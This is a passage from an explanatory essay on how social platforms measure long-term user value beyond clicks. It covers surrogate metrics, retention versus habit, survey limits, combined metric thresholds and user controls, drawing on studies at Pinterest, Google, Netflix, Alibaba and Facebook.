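They set the upper threshold so that 80 per cent of the boosted videos would deserve the boost. The target for demotions was only 60 per cent, but a video just below the lower threshold was demoted only slightly.

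The accuracy in the earlier table came from people's real survey answers, but the ranking had to rely on predicted ones. The real answers also shared little information with any single engagement signal, which suggests that they add something new but also makes them hard to predict from behaviour.

The table shows the main results of a 14-day test. The paper lists only metrics that changed significantly.

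| Metric | Change (%) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | 0.004 to 0.056 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | 0.069 to 0.269 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Content that users reported | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
| "Not interested" taps | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |

Sessions rose by about one in 3,300, an increase only just distinguishable from zero. The evidence that people saw less unwanted content is much stronger. The researchers designed the question to improve retention, but its clearest effect was on quality.

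People can return the next day without benefiting in the long term. A prompt can bring them back for weeks before they learn to ignore it, as with notifications. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only short-term return and do not establish long-term value to users.

### When an early signal can replace a later outcome

Waiting a year to judge every change would be slow, and some users would spend that year on a worse system. For similar reasons, doctors often judge treatments meant to prevent strokes by their effect on blood pressure, rather than waiting to count strokes. Analysts can judge changes to a recommender system in the same way, using a surrogate metric in place of the long-term outcome. Usually they combine several measures of what users do in the first weeks into a surrogate index, which predicts that outcome.

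*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the conditions for this to work. The experiment must assign users at random, or in a way that the analysts can correct for. The early signals must also carry all the information that the treatment gives about the later outcome. In symbols,

E[Y | S, X, new system] = E[Y | S, X, old system]

Here Y is the later outcome, S is the set of early signals, and X is what the platform already knew about the user. Surrogacy requires that two similar users who behave identically in the first two weeks have the same expected future outcome, even if they used different systems. Comparability requires that the link between S and Y be the same in the experiment as in the older data from which the analysts learned it.

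Suppose that 60 per cent of users who save an image in a given week are still active three months later, compared with 30 per cent of those who don't. If a change raises the share of users who save an image from 20 to 30 per cent, the index predicts that the share still active will rise from 36 to 39 per cent. Three different changes could produce that prediction.

| What the change does | Predicted effect (points) | True effect (points) |
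|---|---|---|
| Suggests recipes that people save and come back to cook | +3 | +3 |
| Does the same, but adds notifications that drive people away | +3 | −2 |
| Makes the save button bigger | +3 | 0 |

The notifications affect later use in ways that don't involve saving. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) says that such effects are common in practice, and that analysts cannot check for them directly if they have never observed the treatment and the later outcome together. The bigger button fails because saving predicts returning but does not cause it. People planning a wedding, for example, do both because of the wedding. A bigger button may lead people to save more images, but it does not give them more reason to return.

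Adding early signals makes the index more likely to cover every route, but does not remove shared causes such as the wedding. In the worst case, early engagement rises while later retention falls, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox.

Many companies use a simpler method, the "autosurrogate" described by Sigerson and colleagues. It takes the early effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as an estimate of the later effect on the same metric. At Pandora, the effect of ads on listening more than tripled after the first month, so a factor of about 3.5 would have worked. But multiplying by a positive factor can't predict when an early gain will become a loss, or the reverse.

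Surrogates have a fairly good record where researchers have been able to check them. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to decide which *Boston Globe* subscribers should get discounts. After the first month, its estimates of the effects on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from those observed later. Targeting subscribers by their actual revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. Subscriptions are a favourable case, however, because whether someone is still paying after a few months is a good predictor of whether they will be paying a year later.

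The Netflix analysis of 200 A/B tests, in which early and late launch decisions agreed 95 per cent of the time, also used surrogates. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that the launch decisions in that analysis had a precision of only 79 per cent. Both figures can be true because most changes are not worth launching. Suppose the 14-day predictions approve 100 changes out of 1,000. If 21 of those approvals are mistakes, and 29 other changes are wrongly rejected, the early and late decisions still agree in 950 cases. Some of the apparent mistakes may be due to noise in the 63-day results, but a team that launched every change the predictions approved could still be wrong about one time in five.

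### Finding early signals at Google and Pinterest

Companies also use surrogates as targets for ranking, which is more demanding than using them to judge tests. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Yuyan Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) searched the logs of a Google platform with billions of users for patterns of behaviour that predicted more frequent visits five months later. They compared only users who had started out visiting equally often, so that the patterns would not simply identify people who were already frequent visitors. According to Pinterest's later summary, the patterns included high-quality consumption, defined by time spent, and returning to the same item. Google then rewarded a reinforcement-learning recommender for producing these patterns, and the researchers report that this increased return visits, their measure of long-term user experience,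 in several live experiments.

At Pinterest, Dingsu Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting increase in use. They took people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks and recorded what they did on a given day. About 4 per cent of such users were then active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. The researchers screened about a thousand candidate signals for those that predicted this increase.

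Clicks were associated with more later use when the researchers counted them, but with less when they measured them relative to the number of images seen. These measures can move in opposite directions. If someone usually clicks on 5 of the 25 images they see in a day, and today clicks on 10 out of 100, their clicks have doubled but their click rate has halved. Brief contact with many subjects showed the same reversal. Saving images, exploring related ones and engaging deeply with varied content were associated with more later use on both measures.

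Pinterest also found that people who saved images had longer sessions, and that people returned sooner after longer sessions. The typical gap between visits was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes. The researchers note that these links are not causal. For example, someone redecorating a kitchen will save more images, stay longer and return sooner, however the images are ranked.

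Experiments gave better evidence. In tests lasting three to four weeks, ranking images partly by how likely users were to download or screenshot them raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36 per cent and weekly users by about 0.1 per cent.

Pinterest also penalised images that people were likely to open and leave within a second without doing anything more. This improved the overall metrics on the home page, but longer measurement showed that less active users, whom Pinterest was most likely to lose, were visiting and engaging less. For them, even a half-second look often led to further activity. After Pinterest lowered the threshold to half a second for this group, the trends for daily and weekly users were positive over a month among both less active and more active users.

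Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *DCEO* that a signal can accurately predict a long-term goal without the goal improving when ranking pushes the signal up. Their system for Alibaba's shopping search estimates how much a user's later spending would rise if a signal rose by a fixed percentage. It then chooses the weights on clicks, purchases and other predictions that maximise this rise. In a 41-day test, sales were 0.36 per cent higher than with the conventional signal. Because the system learns these effects from ordinary logs, unrecorded factors that influence both the signal and spending could still bias its estimates. The test is good evidence that the weights increased sales, but higher spending is the company's goal and not necessarily the user's.

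### Whether returning shows value or habit

Platforms have a reasonable case for using retention as a metric. People can scroll without thinking, but they usually have to decide to open an app, and they can stop using one that disappoints them. Companies can measure retention for every user, and a misleading thumbnail does little to improve it. Measures of later use can also reveal mistakes that early clicks don't, as they did when Facebook removed its protections against clickbait for some users.

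The main objection to using return visits is that people also return out of habit. In *Impatient Bandits* (2023), an earlier paper on Spotify's podcast recommender, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues write that long-term metrics often capture satisfaction better, but also that social platforms may want to encourage "habitual engagement".

If habits form as readily as they faded in the digital addiction experiment, people who spend ten extra minutes a day because of a change would still spend about three extra minutes a day in the weeks after the company withdrew it. Retention would rise whether or not people valued the extra time. When participants in the experiment could limit their own use, most did, which suggests that many would not want the extra time.

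Even without habit, retention is a poor measure of how much people benefit. In the two-selves model, the user returns as long as a visit is worth anything, so sessions worth 10 and sessions worth 1 would produce the same number of visits. People may also stay because their friends are there.

*Retentive Relevance* reports that adding users' answers about whether a video had been worth their time did not improve predictions of next-day return based on their past activity at all. If satisfied users return, those who said yes should have been more likely to come back than their past activity suggested. A single video may matter too little for its effect to show, and satisfaction may take longer than a day to affect behaviour. Still, the result does not support the idea that next-day return measures whether people found their time well spent.

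Some kinds of return are more informative than others. *Save, Revisit, Retain* describes how Pinterest ranks related images partly by how likely people are to save them and come back to them later. Someone who reopens a saved recipe a week later probably had a use for it. In an experiment on 24 million people, this ranking change increased the number of active users by 0.1 per cent. But people can also return because of a notification or because they simply see the image again, and the paper calls identifying the cause of a return a core difficulty.

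A platform could separate habit from value by asking people whether they want to use it as much as they do. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats widespread regret and reports of lost self-control as signs that a design is failing its users. Moehring and colleagues cite a 2024 Harris Poll in which almost half of Generation Z users reportedly wished that TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented, while far fewer said the same of YouTube or Netflix. People can wish that nobody had an app without wanting to stop using it themselves, so the poll may reflect social pressure as well as habit.

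### Why surveys about the whole service are not enough

Surveys about a whole service avoid the problem of judging one video at a time, but ranking changes have little effect on the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on well-being, polarisation and similar outcomes are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 6,400 answers in each group, and an effect of 0.01 would take 160,000. If one person in fifty answers, detecting the smaller effect would mean asking eight million people in each group.

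Surveys have a more serious weakness when they compare users with a holdout group, because they can miss effects that reach both groups. Facebook's move to meaningful social interactions is an example. In a 2018 test against a holdout, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people, comparing users with a six-month holdout, found no difference in general well-being. A company that judged the change by satisfaction would therefore have approved it, as Facebook did using its other metrics. But neither comparison could measure the full effect of any angrier posts by publishers and political parties, because those posts reached the holdout group too.

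### Combining metrics and setting limits

Each replacement for clicks fails in different ways, so platforms usually combine several. They can use a weighted sum or set minimums for some of the measures, and the two methods can lead to different choices of ranking formula.

| Formula | Change in visits (%) | Change in high ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | −2 |
| B | +0.2 | +1 |
| C | −0.1 | +3 |
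| D | 0 | +2 |

A company that looks only at visits picks A. If it scores each option by the change in visits plus 0.12 times the change in ratings, it picks B, and if it raises that weight to 0.2, it picks C. No weight would make it pick D, because either B or C always scores higher. But a company that wants the best ratings it can get without losing visits would pick D.

Companies can use limits to protect engagement or to override it. Mark Zuckerberg protected engagement when he refused to launch fixes that materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Pinterest does something similar when it chooses weights that improve retention while holding immediate engagement steady. A change that helped users but reduced clicks would fail that test. YouTube's rule on borderline videos, by contrast, can override both engagement and satisfaction. Someone has to decide which videos are borderline,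 though, and people disagree about that.

Noise can also weaken a limit. If a team may launch any change that causes no statistically significant drop in satisfaction, it can launch twenty changes that each lower satisfaction by 0.3 per cent, too little to detect. Together they would lower it by about 6 per cent. Checking the limit against a long-term holdout group that receives none of the twenty changes would catch this.

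None of these methods prevents a system from earning better ratings by changing what people like. A penalty on preference shift is meant to prevent this.

### Letting users choose

User controls let people say directly what they want to see. Where they exist, the Knight-Georgetown Institute considers them the best evidence of long-term value, ahead of the accounts people follow, surveys, and predictions based on any of these. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few per cent of people used controls other than following accounts. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold with methods such as prompts and more visible buttons.

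Default settings strongly affect what users end up with. When Meta showed the number of likes on posts by default and let people hide it, 0.72 per cent did so, but when it hid the number by default, 35 per cent left it hidden. We can't tell from either figure how many people prefer hidden likes, since most may not care enough to change a setting. A platform therefore cannot assume that users who leave their settings alone approve of its feed.

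Feedback from the few people who use controls can still improve recommendations for everyone else. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict when people would dismiss a post, using signals such as taps on the X in its corner. Ranking with these predictions raised "worth your time" survey responses by 3.3 per cent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent. Platforms need to protect such signals from organised groups, because people also report or block posts to reduce their reach.

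The alternative that platforms most often offer is a chronological feed, but in the 2020 experiments it increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. It also rewards accounts for posting constantly. Moehring and colleagues instead want platforms to offer at least one feed designed for long-term value, and to obey the preferences that users set. Children would get such a feed by default, or one without personalisation if the platform did not know what was good for them. For countries outside the United States, where free-speech law puts fewer limits on regulation, they propose making the long-term feed the default for everyone.

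They would also require platforms to publish their ranking weights, grouped into quarters from lowest to highest, and the metrics they use to reward product teams. The team metrics may be more revealing, because a company can add a survey term to its formula and still promote the engineers who raise daily use. Platforms would also have to publish the results of their year-long holdouts and let an independent auditor check them. Without an auditor, a company could neglect the old system until the new one looked good by comparison.

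The proposals leave each platform to decide how to measure long-term value. Moehring and colleagues say the evidence must include what users explicitly want, yet they list daily active use among the measures a platform might disclose. A company could therefore publish a year of rising visits as proof of long-term value. The required holdouts would make that harder, because they must also include surveys or interviews and measures of harm. But the holdouts compare users who see posts from the same creators, so they would miss much of what happened on Facebook after 2018. To help fill that gap, outsiders could check whether posts were getting angrier if platforms regularly published samples of their most widely seen posts, which Moehring and colleagues propose separately.
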